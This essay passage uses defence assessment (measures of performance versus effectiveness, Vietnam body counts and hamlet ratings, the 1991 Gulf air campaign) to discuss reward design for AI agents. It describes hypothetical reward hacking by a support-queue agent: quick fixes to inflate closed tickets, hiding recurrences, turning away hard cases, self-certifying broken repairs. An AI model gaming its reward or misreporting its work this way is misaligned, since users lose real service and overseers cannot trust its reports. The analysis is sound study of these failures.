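# Rewarding AI Agents for Intended Effects Rather Than Countable Actions: Lessons from Defence Assessment

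## How defence assessment separates actions from effects, and what a reward is

Operation assessment is the work of finding out whether a military operation is achieving its purpose. The staff officers who do it record what their own forces did, such as flights flown or roads cleared, separately from what changed in the world afterwards. Engineers who train AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, must similarly decide whether the numerical score used in training should reward actions or the changes those actions were meant to bring about. Changes are closer to what people wanted, but they appear more slowly than actions, are harder to observe and often have several causes. Actions are easy to count and easy to increase.

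### Tasks, effects and their measures

The current American reference is *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), which writes procedures shared by the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force. Most of the manual's definitions come from joint doctrine, the publications that govern how the services plan and fight together.

A *task* is an action that a proper authority assigns to a person or unit. An *effect* is the physical or behavioural state of a system that results from an action, though doctrine also uses the word for a change in a condition or in behaviour. An *objective* is the clearly defined, attainable goal of an operation, and the *end state* is the set of conditions that must hold before the commander's objectives count as achieved. Planners start with the end state and work back to the tasks. Forces then perform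 those tasks to create effects that support the objectives. Doctrine still uses the term "effect", although the American joint command dropped a planning method called effects-based operations in 2008, after Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon.

An *indicator* is a specific piece of information from which a staff can infer the condition of something. ALSSA divides indicators into two types. A *measure of performance* (MOP) shows how well a force carries out an action. A *measure of effectiveness* (MOE) tracks change in the state of a system by comparing observations over time, so it needs a *baseline*, a picture of conditions when the assessment begins. If a unit has orders to secure the borders of a country that proxy forces have been attacking for two years, the records of those two years are the baseline. Without those records, the staff has to start from the day its orders arrive and may be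 unable to tell whether the attacks were already declining.

The measures of performance (MOPs) in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Commander's Handbook* of 2011 include clearing a route, dropping 60,000 leaflets over a village, sending out 35 press releases and spending $15,000 to finish a schoolhouse. Its measures of effectiveness (MOEs) for a safe and secure environment include a fall in insurgent activity, fewer civilians hurt by mines, and a change in what selected groups of people think. A headquarters can confirm most of the MOPs from its own files, but somebody has to find out about other people to assess the MOEs.

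According to ALSSA, staffs use MOPs to answer "Are we doing things right?" and MOEs to answer "Are we doing the right things?" They usually choose the correct MOPs easily but have difficulty choosing the correct MOEs. Joint Staff J7's *Assessment and Risk* (2020), a best-practice paper by a team that trains headquarters staffs, ties the questions to levels of command: tactical headquarters mostly check tasks, operational headquarters look for changes in the environment, and theatre commands ask whether the campaign is accomplishing its mission. The trainers warn against assessing what one can instead of what one should, and they report seeing assessments that measured the level of activity when they should have measured progress.

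Six questions frame every assessment in the 2026 manual:

- How has the operational environment changed (that is, the conditions and influences that bear on the commander's decisions)?
- How effective is a set of activities in accomplishing the objectives?
- What caused the activities to work, or prevented them from working?
- Do the changes in the environment call for a change in operations?
- What opportunities or risks lie ahead?
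- What does the force need to do?

None of them asks how much the force did. The third is the hard one, because it asks for a cause.

### Why a completed task does not prove an effect

ALSSA gives three reasons why an action may not have its intended effect. The force may have performed the wrong task, it may have performed the right task badly, or the adversary may have countered it. In a raid on an airfield, for example, the enemy may have moved its aircraft away the week before, the bombs may miss the runway, or enemy engineers may fill the craters overnight. A carefully compiled MOP will show that the bombs missed the runway, since it measures whether the crews met the standard for the task, but it will not show that the aircraft had already gone or that the craters were filled.

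An effect can also appear without the task having caused it. ALSSA treats any plan as a set of causal hypotheses that certain tasks will bring about certain changes, and assessment as the test of those hypotheses. Allies, enemies and third parties act in the same environment for their own reasons, so assessors must look at several indicators together and try to rule out rival explanations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a case where this is nearly impossible. Leaflets and broadcasts urge enemy soldiers to surrender while ground troops are attacking them. If more soldiers surrender, nobody can say with much confidence how many did so because of the leaflets.

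McCormick (2010), an army major who taught at the US Command and General Staff College, works through such a chain from start to finish. A planning staff wants less violence in a country just out of war. It finds published research suggesting that protecting the population reduces violence, and a report from Kosovo that foot patrols protect the population. Together these make a theory that more patrols will make people safer and so reduce violence. The number and length of patrols, and the ground they cover, are MOPs. Safety is too abstract to count, so the staff needs a proxy, such as the number of people fleeing their homes. For violence it can use police figures, though these cover only what people report, and a successful rebuilding project may attract attacks. If patrols increase and violence does not fall, the theory may be wrong, perhaps because the patrols make the troops look like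 occupiers, or the theory may be right and the indicators bad. McCormick borrows this scheme from programme evaluation, the study of whether public programmes work, where people call the two kinds of measure outputs and outcomes.

An assessment can measure an effect rather than an action and still measure the wrong effect. In the Battle of the Atlantic, the Second World War campaign against German submarines, Allied leaders debated whether to judge success by submarines sunk or by Allied ships sunk. Both are effects, but the objective was to protect shipping. Joint Staff J7 credits the choice of Allied ships sunk with changing how the Allies fought the campaign.

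Even a well-chosen MOE can change its meaning during an operation. ALSSA imagines a unit that moves into a new area and counts the tips local people give it about the enemy. At first the count rises, which suggests growing trust. Later it falls. If clashes with the enemy are falling too, the likely reason is that few enemies remain to report, so the fall is also a good sign. An officer can interpret both changes correctly, but a fixed rule that rewarded every rise and punished every fall would treat the later success as a failure.

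### The air superiority example

The manual's appendix on MOPs and MOEs shows how the levels fit together in a plan to win air superiority, meaning enough control of the sky for friendly forces to operate without serious interference from the air. Each item has a number linking it to the item above.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective 1 | Combined forces gain air superiority near the capital by Phase 4 |
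| Effect 1.1 | Enemy air forces near the capital are down to less than 30% by Phase 3.2 |
| MOEs 1.1.1 to 1.1.5 | Change since the end of Phase 2 in contacts with the adversary; the adversary's momentum in combat; pessimistic signals between adversaries; enemy combat patrols; contacts with forces of platoon size or larger |
| Task 1.1.1 | Air interdiction missions against enemy airfields through Phase 3 |
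| MOPs 1.1.1.1 and 1.1.1.2 | Change since the end of Phase 2 in interdiction sorties against those airfields; surveillance tracks of enemy aircraft |

The structure is sound, but the five MOEs poorly match the effect they are listed under. A platoon is a ground unit of a few dozen soldiers, and contacts with platoons can fall because the front line moved. "Contacts" and "combat patrols" could, on a generous reading, refer to aircraft, but the example does not restrict them to aircraft. Pessimistic signals are at best a clue to morale. No measure on the list counts the enemy's serviceable aircraft, its usable runways or the flights it can still mount, and the effect does not specify what the 30% is a percentage of. The one item that plainly concerns enemy aircraft, the surveillance tracks, is listed among the MOPs, and more tracks could mean either that the enemy is flying more or that friendly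 forces are watching more closely.

The most likely explanation is that the five MOEs were copied from an earlier example. A few pages before, ALSSA lists sample measures for a place called City A, which include the same five and one about roadside bombs on a supply route. The five suit a ground fight in a town. For the air example, counting enemy sorties over the capital per day and comparing the count with the weeks before the strikes would have been much closer to measuring the effect.

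The sortie MOP is also flawed because an MOP is defined as a measure of how well a force performs an action, and a change in the number of sorties shows only how many were flown. The number may even rise because earlier raids failed and the crews had to go back. The step from effect to objective is another hypothesis. Cutting the enemy's air force to less than 30% might still leave the sky over the capital dangerous if the enemy's ground-based missiles were intact.

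So the manual's own illustration does not apply the distinction cleanly, which is some evidence of how hard MOEs are to choose. The manual's recent history also suggests this. Until 2017, joint doctrine treated MOPs and MOEs as criteria and used "indicator" for the evidence used to assess them. The revised definitions made both of them types of indicator, so ALSA's *Operation Assessment* (2020), the previous edition, cut its detailed discussion of them. The 2026 edition restored the discussion as an appendix, on the grounds that the two labels are useful because they separate performance from effectiveness. That seems right, since sorties flown and enemy aircraft lost look like the same sort of fact in an undivided list of indicators.

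In 2011 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told staffs not to link measures of performance (MOPs) to measures of effectiveness (MOEs), calling the attempt "a proven waste of time", and in 2026 ALSSA still gives the two no hierarchical relationship. An MOP applies to a task and an MOE to an effect, and the only link between them is the plan's claim that the task produces the effect. Assessors should keep the measures separate so that they observe the environment without regard to how busy the force has been. They look at both together afterwards, when they want to know why something fell short.

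### Rewards, policies and proxies

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, observes the new state and receives a number, the *reward*. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its *policy*; in an agent built on a language model, the model itself plays this part. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over an *episode*, one attempt at a job from beginning to end, becomes as large as possible on average. If r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

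r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

The designer often multiplies later rewards by a factor below one so that they count for less. These numbers are the only part of the calculation that reflects what the designer wants.

An *outcome reward* depends only on the result of the episode. It lets the agent find its own route, but if an episode has two hundred steps, a single number at the end gives little information about which of them helped. A *process reward* gives that information by scoring the steps themselves, but it requires somebody to recognise a good step before knowing the result. The *state-change reward* that the StateForge system uses is a type of outcome reward that compares the environment before and after the agent acted, which makes it similar to the MOE.

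Almost every reward is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designer wants, just as the number of people fleeing their homes was used as a measure of safety in McCormick's example. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward in a way that does not serve the designer's purpose. It requires no intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the reward.

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. In its usual wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The proxy can be written as P = V + E, where V is the value to the designer and E is the measurement error. E may be small among ordinary policies, in which case P is a fair guide to V. But training searches for policies with the highest P, and a high P can come from a high V or a high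 E. When E is easier to raise than V, training tends to find policies with a high E.

### A support queue in both vocabularies

Imagine an agent that runs a company's computer support queue. Employees report faults, each report opens a ticket, and the agent works through the tickets. In the language of assessment the job looks like this:

| Term | In the support queue |
|---|---|
| End state | Employees can work without computer trouble |
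| Objective | Fewer working hours lost to faults this year |
| Effect | Faults stay fixed |
| MOE | Faults that recur within 30 days, compared with the months before the agent took over |
| Task | Deal with each ticket |
| MOP | Tickets closed |

Suppose the company gives the agent one point per closed ticket. A fault comes back half the time after a quick fix, such as a restart, and one time in ten after a proper repair. Each return opens a new ticket, which the agent closes for another point. If the agent treats the fault the same way each time, it closes an average of 1/(1 − p) tickets per fault, where p is the chance of a return. It therefore earns an average of two points per fault with quick fixes and about 1.1 with proper repairs, and quick fixes also take less time. The number of closed tickets rises as the service gets worse, even though every log entry is true.

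A reward for low recurrence removes this incentive and creates others. The agent could make tickets awkward to reopen, record a returning fault under a new name, or turn away difficult cases. The signal also arrives a month late, after the agent has handled many other tickets. ALSSA asks that an indicator be responsive, meaning that it should change within a time that matters to the operation, and 30 days is slow for a training signal. If the company replaces its network in the same month, recurrences will fall without any help from the agent.

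ALSSA's three reasons apply fairly well to the agent. It may do the wrong task, such as restarting a printer when the fault is in the network, or do the right task badly, such as mistyping a setting. An enemy's countermove has only a weak equivalent, such as a software update that undoes the repair, because no one is trying to keep the printers broken.

The distinction between MOPs and MOEs does not match the one between process rewards and outcome rewards. If each episode is one ticket, "ticket closed" is the result of the episode, so the agent would receive an outcome reward for it. Comparing the ticket database before and after would even show a change of state, from open to closed, while the printer still did not print. Joint Staff J7 lists a completed school as an MOP, apparently for the same reason. The building is a physical change in the world, but it shows only that the builders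 did what they were told. Whether a measure counts as an MOE depends on which system the designer cares about, in this case the database or the printers.

A reward also has to be a single number, so a designer who cares about recurrences, speed and polite replies will score each one, weight the scores and add them up. ALSSA warns staffs against weighting and combining scores from rating scales, arguing that the result has no meaning and that a number is questionable if the assessor cannot tell the commander what unit it is in. A commander can read the separate findings instead, but a designer has to combine the scores to train the agent.

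The largest difference is that an assessment informs a commander's judgment, while a reward goes directly into the training procedure and changes the agent's behaviour without anyone questioning it first. Joint Staff J7 expects commanders to form their own view from field visits and talks with subordinates, and to use the staff's figures to check it. ALSSA tells assessors to test rival hypotheses and look for reasons their preferred one may be wrong. Measures also influence what soldiers do, though. "Organizations manage what they measure," the counterinsurgency adviser David Kilcullen wrote from Kabul in 2009, in a passage that the Joint Chiefs of Staff reprinted. And a designer can stop a training run, look at what the agent is doing and rewrite the reward. But a manager who sees closures and complaints rising together can stop using the closure figure the same afternoon. If that figure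 was the reward, the agent has already learned to restart printers, and the designer has to train that behaviour out.

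## Vietnam: counting enemy dead and rating hamlets

In the Vietnam War, the United States fought alongside the government of South Vietnam against the National Liberation Front (NLF), whose guerrillas Americans called the Viet Cong, and the regular army of North Vietnam. For most of the war, there was no front line whose movement showed who was winning. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted statistics instead, and the American headquarters in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), supplied many.

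Many of the early statistics were measures of performance, such as the number of fortified hamlets built. Moïse writes in *The War in Numbers* that in 1964 American advisers began using another, the number of fishing boats searched for weapons each month, to judge the South Vietnamese navy's coastal patrols. According to the officer in command, the patrols then went where fishing boats were packed together, because crews could search many of them quickly, and spent less time in waters where they were more likely to find the enemy.

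The best-known measures of the following years were meant to show results. American policy from 1965 to 1967 relied on wearing down the enemy's forces (attrition) and bringing the countryside under the government's control (pacification). *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) describes how officials created reporting systems to measure progress in both.

### The theory behind the body count

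Washington never allowed a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos, so American commanders hoped to win by killing communist soldiers in the South faster than the other side could replace them. The reasoning can be written as

S₂ = S₁ + R − L,

where S₁ and S₂ are the enemy's strength at the start and end of a month, R is the number of soldiers added and L is the number lost. MACV was looking for the "crossover point", at which L would exceed R. After that the enemy's forces would shrink, and its leaders might give up once they saw that they could not win. Mushen and Schroden (2014), in *Are We Winning?*, a history of operation assessment, call the body count the primary measure of progress from 1966 to 1968.

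Units counted the enemy dead after a fight and sent the number to MACV. MACV added 28 more for every hundred known dead, and 35 by 1967, to allow for men who would later die of their wounds or never fight again. The total was its estimate of L.

The purpose of the war was the survival of the South Vietnamese government, and the count of enemy dead was relevant to that purpose only under certain conditions. American forces had to be able to push enemy losses above replacements. North Vietnam had to be unable or unwilling to respond by sending more men. Enemy leaders also had to decide to stop fighting because their army was shrinking. Without these conditions, the count was a measure of performance, showing how much killing the troops had done, rather than a measure of effectiveness, even though each death was a change in the world.

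The count could not test the theory either. Suppose the enemy lost 8,000 men in one month and 9,000 in the next, and added 10,000 in each. The second month would look better on the body count, although the enemy had grown in both. To know whether attrition was working, MACV needed good figures for the enemy's strength, but these were among its least reliable. Its estimate for guerrillas and militia stayed at exactly 112,760 from May 1966 until October 1967. In May 1967 the chief of intelligence was ready to raise it by more than half, but General William Westmoreland, the commander of MACV, blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react.

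That summer, even the lowest figures analysts could defend implied a total well over 400,000, while the published total was 297,000. MACV dealt with the discrepancy by leaving the militias and the NLF's political staff out of its total, which dropped from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October. Meanwhile, North Vietnamese troops were moving south in large numbers. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968, MACV listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it admitted that there had been 93,501 in January.

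The figures also conflicted with each other. A CIA book review recounts how Sam Adams, an analyst at the agency, found that huge numbers of Viet Cong were deserting. Desertions and body counts together implied that the enemy could hardly fight for much longer, yet it kept fighting. Adams then questioned the official estimate of the enemy's strength.

### Careers and inflated counts

According to Moïse, MACV pressed unit commanders hard for high body counts, and officers who did not report them risked being passed over for promotion. Douglas Kinnard, a brigadier general who served two tours in Vietnam and later became a political scientist, overheard a colonel tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general answered, "Well, brigade commanders aren't," according to the account reprinted in *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91*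 (2013).

A commander could raise the count by killing more enemy soldiers, counting civilians killed in the crossfire, or making up a number. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, commanded a battalion in Vietnam. He recalled that people would radio him after a battle to ask for the count, and would tell him to invent one when he said he did not know it. Some commanders resisted. Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer quoted by HistoryNet that he did not know his division's body count and did not much care.

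In 1974 Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Jones (2026) reports that 64% replied, or about 111 men. Of these, 61% said that the counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with one's own, a misleading way to estimate progress. Their answers deserve a good deal of weight because they were admitting that forces under their own command had filed false reports, and Kinnard had promised them anonymity. Some may still have been glad to blame the statistics for a war that had gone badly. The answers do not show how much the counts were inflated. Kinnard later told *The Washington Post* that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the wording Jones gives.

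The national total may not have been far wrong. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, puts the error at no more than 15 or 20%. It argues that small infantry patrols were the most likely to inflate their counts, but that artillery and bombing caused the largest share of the deaths and were assessed more cautiously. Moïse also thinks that total enemy losses were not seriously exaggerated, but because uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. Troops could seldom inspect the places that bombs and shells had hit, the communists often carried away their dead, and disease killed many more. The two explanations differ on how often anyone assessed the results of bombing, but both make the total more credible than the officers' stories suggest.

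Even so, a total that is about right because large errors cancel out is useless for judging a particular battalion, and careers depended on the battalion's number. A perfect count would not have saved the strategy either. The *War on the Rocks* article itself attributes the failure to the crossover equation, because North Vietnam could decide how many men to send. Mushen and Schroden likewise call the body count a metric derived from a failed strategic model.

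### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which began in January 1967 at McNamara's request, was an attempt to directly measure an effect, control of the countryside. A hamlet is a small settlement, and several hamlets make up a village. Every month the American adviser in each district graded all its hamlets. Staff at province level reviewed the grades and sent them to Saigon, where analysts processed them by computer.

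The worksheet covered 35 topics. Some concerned security, such as Viet Cong attacks and political activity and the hamlet's defence plans. Others concerned development, including schools, health care, public works and how well officials responded to what people wanted. In hamlets rated A, the government had essentially eliminated the NLF and was providing services. Hamlets rated B or C were reasonably secure. The NLF had a significant presence at night in D hamlets and dominated the night in E hamlets. Hamlets rated VC were plainly under NLF control.

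MACV converted the worksheets to numbers and combined them into one "overall pacification number" for the country's defence leaders. Averaging makes different places look the same. If A counts as 5 and E as 1, a hamlet with excellent services but guerrillas in the streets every night can score 3, the same as a hamlet rated C in everything. Mushen and Schroden object that this kind of local detail was lost by the time the ratings reached Saigon.

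The table groups the hamlet figures that Moïse gives.

| Date | A, B and C | D and E | VC | Share in A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 4,700 | 3,250 | 3,880 | 40% |
| January 1968 | 5,331 | 2,677 | 3,838 | 45% |
| May 1968 | 4,679 | 2,882 | 4,002 | 40% |
| January 1969 | 6,851 | 1,646 | 2,850 | 60% |
| January 1970 | 9,174 | 1,567 | 599 | 81% |

The ratings fell after the Tet Offensive, so the system could record a setback. But the percentages leave out hamlets that nobody had rated, and in January 1969 there were 1,668 of them. If none of those belonged in the top three categories, the share for that month was 53%. The system could also miss communities that the NLF controlled completely, because any that the South Vietnamese government did not recognise as hamlets were not counted as VC hamlets either. The Americans found and added hundreds of missing hamlets during 1967.

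Officials could also report the share of the population living in secure hamlets, which was 62% in January 1968, higher than the share of hamlets rated secure. One reason was that American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling had driven almost everyone out of some NLF areas. When people flee a VC hamlet for a B hamlet, the population figure improves even though the government has gained no ground. Counting secure hamlets also encourages spreading control thinly over many places, and by 1969 the official policy was "fast-and-thin" pacification. In January 1970 fewer than 4% of hamlets were rated A. Moïse does not claim that the rating system caused this policy, and a government that had just regained territory had other reasons to spread out quickly.

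### How well the ratings held up

An army evaluation unit hired the company Simulmatics to test the system in the second half of 1967. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) questioned advisers in forty districts. In 28 of these, Vietnamese interviewers, most of them students from Saigon, also spoke to 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The researchers turned the interviews into ratings and compared them with the advisers' grades. This tested reliability, meaning whether different observers agree, but the researchers could not test validity because they had no independent record of actual conditions in the hamlets.

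A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement in how two sets of ratings vary, and 0 means no relationship. The advisers' grades had these correlations with the other ratings:

| Compared with | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Residents | 0.07 | – | – |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was basically sound and reasonably reliable for security trends, but less clearly so for development. They relied partly on most grades coming within one letter of the other ratings. This is a weak test, because the advisers and residents agreed within one letter in 68.9% of hamlets, and the researchers calculated that chance alone would have produced 66.8%.

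The agreement with hamlet chiefs is not fully independent evidence either, because 45% of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources. In 70% of districts, advisers said they had only Vietnamese sources apart from their own observation. They saw least of the districts with low security, where their own observation mattered most. Of the eleven advisers who considered their district's security low, seven had visited fewer than 60% of its hamlets. The interviewers could not work in E or VC hamlets.

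The advisers were not to blame for some of the weak correlations. Residents could answer questions on only 16 of the 35 topics, and the comparison ratings also contained errors, which lower any correlation. Leaving out the worst hamlets narrowed the range of grades, which usually lowers correlations too.

The study found mixed evidence on whether advisers inflated their ratings. On average, the advisers were more than one letter grade above the analysts in seven districts and more than one letter below in only one. They were more optimistic about development but slightly more pessimistic about security than the other raters. The researchers also found that grades did not rise over an adviser's tour, as they would if he were inventing progress, and concluded that advisers were not inflating their ratings. They argued that a constant bias would leave the trend intact, though this would not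 hold if the bias changed. Moïse, however, considers the whole war and writes that American and Vietnamese officers whose careers benefited from good news often pushed the ratings up.

MACV had revised the system several times before the test. Pool and colleagues recommended judging advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress. They also suggested putting an asterisk on any grade that changed because the adviser had learned something new, so analysts would not mistake it for a change in the hamlet. By 1970, a new version required advisers to answer factual questions that had fixed answers, such as whether a village had idle farmland and whether bad security was the main reason. A computer then calculated the grades, which left advisers less room for judgment, though they still supplied the answers.

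The system's defenders have a fair case. Thomas Thayer, who ran the Pentagon office that analysed the war's statistics, blamed poor data more than the method and still believed that systematic analysis could work in a counterinsurgency. Moïse thinks the hamlet ratings were probably more realistic than either the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) used the ratings and found that killings of civilians varied with the level of territorial control, as existing theories predicted. That pattern would be unlikely if the ratings had no relation to reality.

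### Bernard Fall's tax rolls

Bernard Fall, a historian and political scientist, had tried to answer the same question years earlier using records kept for other purposes. Michael (2010), in *Effective Operational Assessment*, retells the story, largely from Fall's own writings. In 1953 France was fighting communist insurgents in northern Vietnam and believed it held all but about five small patches of the Red River Delta. Fall reasoned that a government in control of a village collects taxes there. He went through the villages' tax rolls and found that most of the delta was not paying. He then checked where the government had placed schoolteachers, whom it assigned centrally. Most of the delta had none, and the villages without teachers matched those that paid no tax. Fall concluded that the communists controlled about 70% of the territory the French thought they held. The French military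 largely ignored him, and the delta fell in 1954.

In 1957 Fall noticed newspaper reports of murdered village chiefs in South Vietnam. He collected a year's worth, 452 in all, and plotted them on a map. Their locations coincided with those of reported bandit attacks, and the interior minister's map of suspected communist cells looked much the same.

A French officer could report that a village was secure even if it was not, but the tax records would show the village paying only if money reached the treasury. The clerks who kept the tax and teaching records were not reporting on the progress of the war, and Fall, who interpreted the records, held no command whose reputation he had to protect. Anyone who wanted to mislead him would have had to falsify both sets of records for the same villages.

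These advantages would have shrunk if the French had started promoting officers for tax receipts. Soldiers could have extorted the money, or the administration could have posted teachers to schools with no pupils. The indicators can also have more than one meaning. A village may fail to pay because it is poor, and fewer chiefs will be murdered when the government protects them, but also when the insurgents have few left to kill. Fall could allow for this because he knew the country and compared several sources.

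### The two systems as rewards

The error term in P = V + E, the formula for a proxy in the previous section, has two parts, the gap between the reported number and the true one, and the gap between the true number and what the designer wants. Inspectors on every battlefield could have removed most of the first gap from the body count, but not the second, which came from the theory of attrition. An accurate count is still a poor proxy if the causal theory connecting it to the goal is wrong, so an agent trained on a perfectly accurate count of enemy dead would have learned to pursue a failing strategy more efficiently. The hamlet ratings measured something closer to the goal, so less of their error came from the theory and more from the reporting.

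Scores tend to drift upward when the people or agents they reward also report them, because a better report is usually easier to produce than a better result. In *Assessing War*, Schroden (2016) reviews a book on wartime assessment and calls the influence of assessments on the units they judge one of the most overlooked parts of the subject. American staffs met the problem again in Afghanistan. Like other reward hacking, the drift requires no intention to cheat. If an army promotes the officers with the highest counts, those who exaggerate will rise even if nobody changes his habits. If the support agent in the earlier example could certify its own repairs, it would earn the full reward for certifying a broken printer as fixed.

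## The 1991 Gulf War air campaign: planning for effects

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. From 17 January 1991, an American-led coalition bombed Iraq and its army in Kuwait for 43 days, sending in ground forces only for the last four. David Deptula, then an American lieutenant colonel, planned most of the air attacks. He regarded Vietnam as a war of scattered attacks that had little to do with the final aim. In planning the attacks on Iraq, he tied each target to a change he wanted in some Iraqi system. One of his early plans had a column headed "effects", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013). The campaign became the model for effects-based operations, which the American joint command later rejected but the Air Force continued to defend.

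### Stopping a system without destroying it

Deptula (2001) argues in *Effects-Based Operations* that a commander needs to control what the enemy can do, and that destruction is only one way to get that control. Cutting the power to Baghdad's air defences takes much less force than destroying every radar and missile site. The aircraft saved can attack other systems on the same night, and an enemy who loses many systems at once has little chance to repair or replace them. Targeting officers had instead learned to work out how many weapons would do a set amount of damage to each target, a practice known as "servicing a target list".

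The first plan for attacking Iraq's air defences followed the older method. Intelligence officers had told the planners that two headquarters, called sector operations centres, controlled the whole network. Each had two bunkers under 37 feet of concrete, rock and earth. Weapons specialists calculated that destroying one bunker would take eight 2,000-pound bombs, dropped one after another on the same spot. Each centre therefore required 16 bombs, carried by eight F-117 stealth aircraft with two bombs each. Attacking both centres would use all 16 F-117s then available for planning.

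In *Planning and Executing the Desert Storm Air Campaign*, Deptula recalls reading a fuller intelligence report. Iraq had four of these centres, and each had three to five smaller ones under it that could take over its work. He reasoned that if a 2,000-pound bomb went off at the far end of his own building, he might survive but would leave immediately, and Iraqi officers would presumably do the same. He rewrote the plan to assign one bomb to most air defence centres and two to a few critical ones.

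| | To destroy | To stop work |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs per sector centre | 16 | 1 or 2 |
| Bombs for all four | 64 | 4 to 8 |
| F-117 loads for all four | 32 | 2 to 4 |

His earlier essay gives a looser limit of two aircraft loads per centre, or four bombs, which is still a quarter of the original number.

Deptula also compares the first plan, which used 16 aircraft for two targets, with the opening attacks of the war, in which 42 F-117s attacked 76 targets. He attributes the whole difference to the change of method, but part of it came from having more flights. Targets per flight did rise about fourteenfold, though few of the added targets can have needed 16 bombs each. The bunker figures are a fairer test and still show a large saving. That saving depended on accuracy, since one bomb is enough only if it hits. The F-117 commander had told Deptula that 34 of 35 practice bombs were direct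 hits. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that some early claims about the accuracy of the campaign's weapons were exaggerated, though it thought their performance may well have been unprecedented.

Planning for effects also required a new way to measure results. A photograph of a bunker hit by one penetrating bomb showed a small hole in the roof, and under the usual rules an analyst would have rated the bunker fully operational. Deptula instead had an officer from the Electronic Security Command tell him every day which centres were still transmitting, and an F-117 attacked each of those centres that night.

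This was a good measure of effectiveness for air defence centres, which had to communicate to do their work. It would have misled him about the Iraqi army in Kuwait. Iraqi commanders there banned radios, in some cases on pain of death, and their troops buried telephone wire between units. Bombs sometimes cut the wire, but soldiers often repaired it within a day. One captured officer said that the order to turn and face the coalition's attack from the west had reached him by field telephone. Coordination collapsed once units began to move and left the wire behind. Before then, nobody listening for radio signals could have told whether the army was cut off or just keeping radio silence.

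### Why the electricity grid suited the method

Iraq's national grid had about 25 major power stations and more than 140 separate transformer stations. Coalition aircraft and missiles struck 18 power stations and nine transformer stations, most of them in the first two days. The strikes, about 280 in all, made almost 88% of the country's generating capacity unavailable. Some plant managers shut down undamaged stations in the hope of escaping attack, so the planners got the effect they wanted there without bombing them.

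Deptula recounts that an intelligence report on 15 February concluded that the attacks on electricity had missed their objective, because some targets had not suffered the required percentage of damage. But Baghdad had no electricity at the time, and the planners had already cut back the strikes. The report was based on the condition of buildings, while the planners wanted to know whether current was flowing.

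Electricity was close to an ideal case for planning by effects. The power stations were few, large and impossible to move, and engineers understood how a failure in one part of a grid spreads to the rest. The planners wanted only a temporary shutdown, and they could observe the result fairly soon. Aircrews and weather satellites saw dark cities by the second night, although Deptula was not convinced until 23 January that at least half the system in central and southern Iraq was down. Even so, the planners used more force than they needed. Analysts suggested after the war that hitting as few as three major stations at once would probably have shut down the grid.

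Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had none of these advantages. The planners began with one main complex on their list and ended with eight nuclear targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) counted five of these as destroyed and two as damaged. By October 1991, United Nations inspectors had found 21 nuclear facilities. The Iraqis had also moved fuel and machinery out of known buildings, so some accurate bombs hit nearly empty ones. The share of known targets destroyed can approach 100% even when the people calculating it do not know about most of the system.

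*Maligned and misunderstood* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009) quotes joint doctrine warning that effects outside the enemy's military system are harder to create, predict and measure, especially effects on beliefs and the adversary's mind. Some planners had hoped that a blackout would loosen Saddam Hussein's hold on Iraqis by showing that he could not keep the lights on in his own capital. The blackout happened, but postwar investigators found no hard evidence that it changed popular attitudes or hampered the leadership.

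### What the blackout did to civilians

The planners meant to limit lasting damage, so their policy was to hit transformers and switching yards, which Iraq could replace fairly quickly, and to spare generator halls. But the memo that explained this most clearly did not reach all the units involved until early February, and American targeting officers had trained to prefer large aiming points. In the end, aircraft hit generator halls and boilers about as often as transformers and switching yards.

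Water purification and sewage treatment depended on the same grid. In May 1991 a Harvard team reported sharp increases in cholera, typhoid, gastroenteritis and malnutrition among Iraqi children. William Arkin of Greenpeace argued that the loss of electricity had contributed to 70,000 to 90,000 excess civilian deaths from April to December 1991, and later cited a total of 111,000 deaths from the war's indirect effects on health. Greenpeace estimated that the bombing directly killed 2,278 civilians. If Arkin's figures are roughly right, the unintended effect was far larger than the harm the planners had tried to avoid by bombing precisely.

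Defenders of the campaign disputed how much of this to blame on the bombing. Saddam Hussein's government put rebuilding Baghdad ahead of the rest of the country and refused the United Nations' terms for selling oil to buy food and medicine, while economic sanctions kept out help with repairs. Iraq also restored its electricity faster than outsiders had expected. A count of excess deaths alone cannot separate the effects of the blackout from those of sanctions, government policy and the failed uprisings that followed the war. These are good reasons not to attribute every death to the bombs, but they do not show that the blackout's share was small. The planners had assumed that Saddam would fall and that the coalition would then supply spare parts to a new government. How long people went without clean water therefore depended on a political forecast rather than on engineering, and the forecast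 proved wrong when Saddam stayed in power.

### The hunt for Scud launchers

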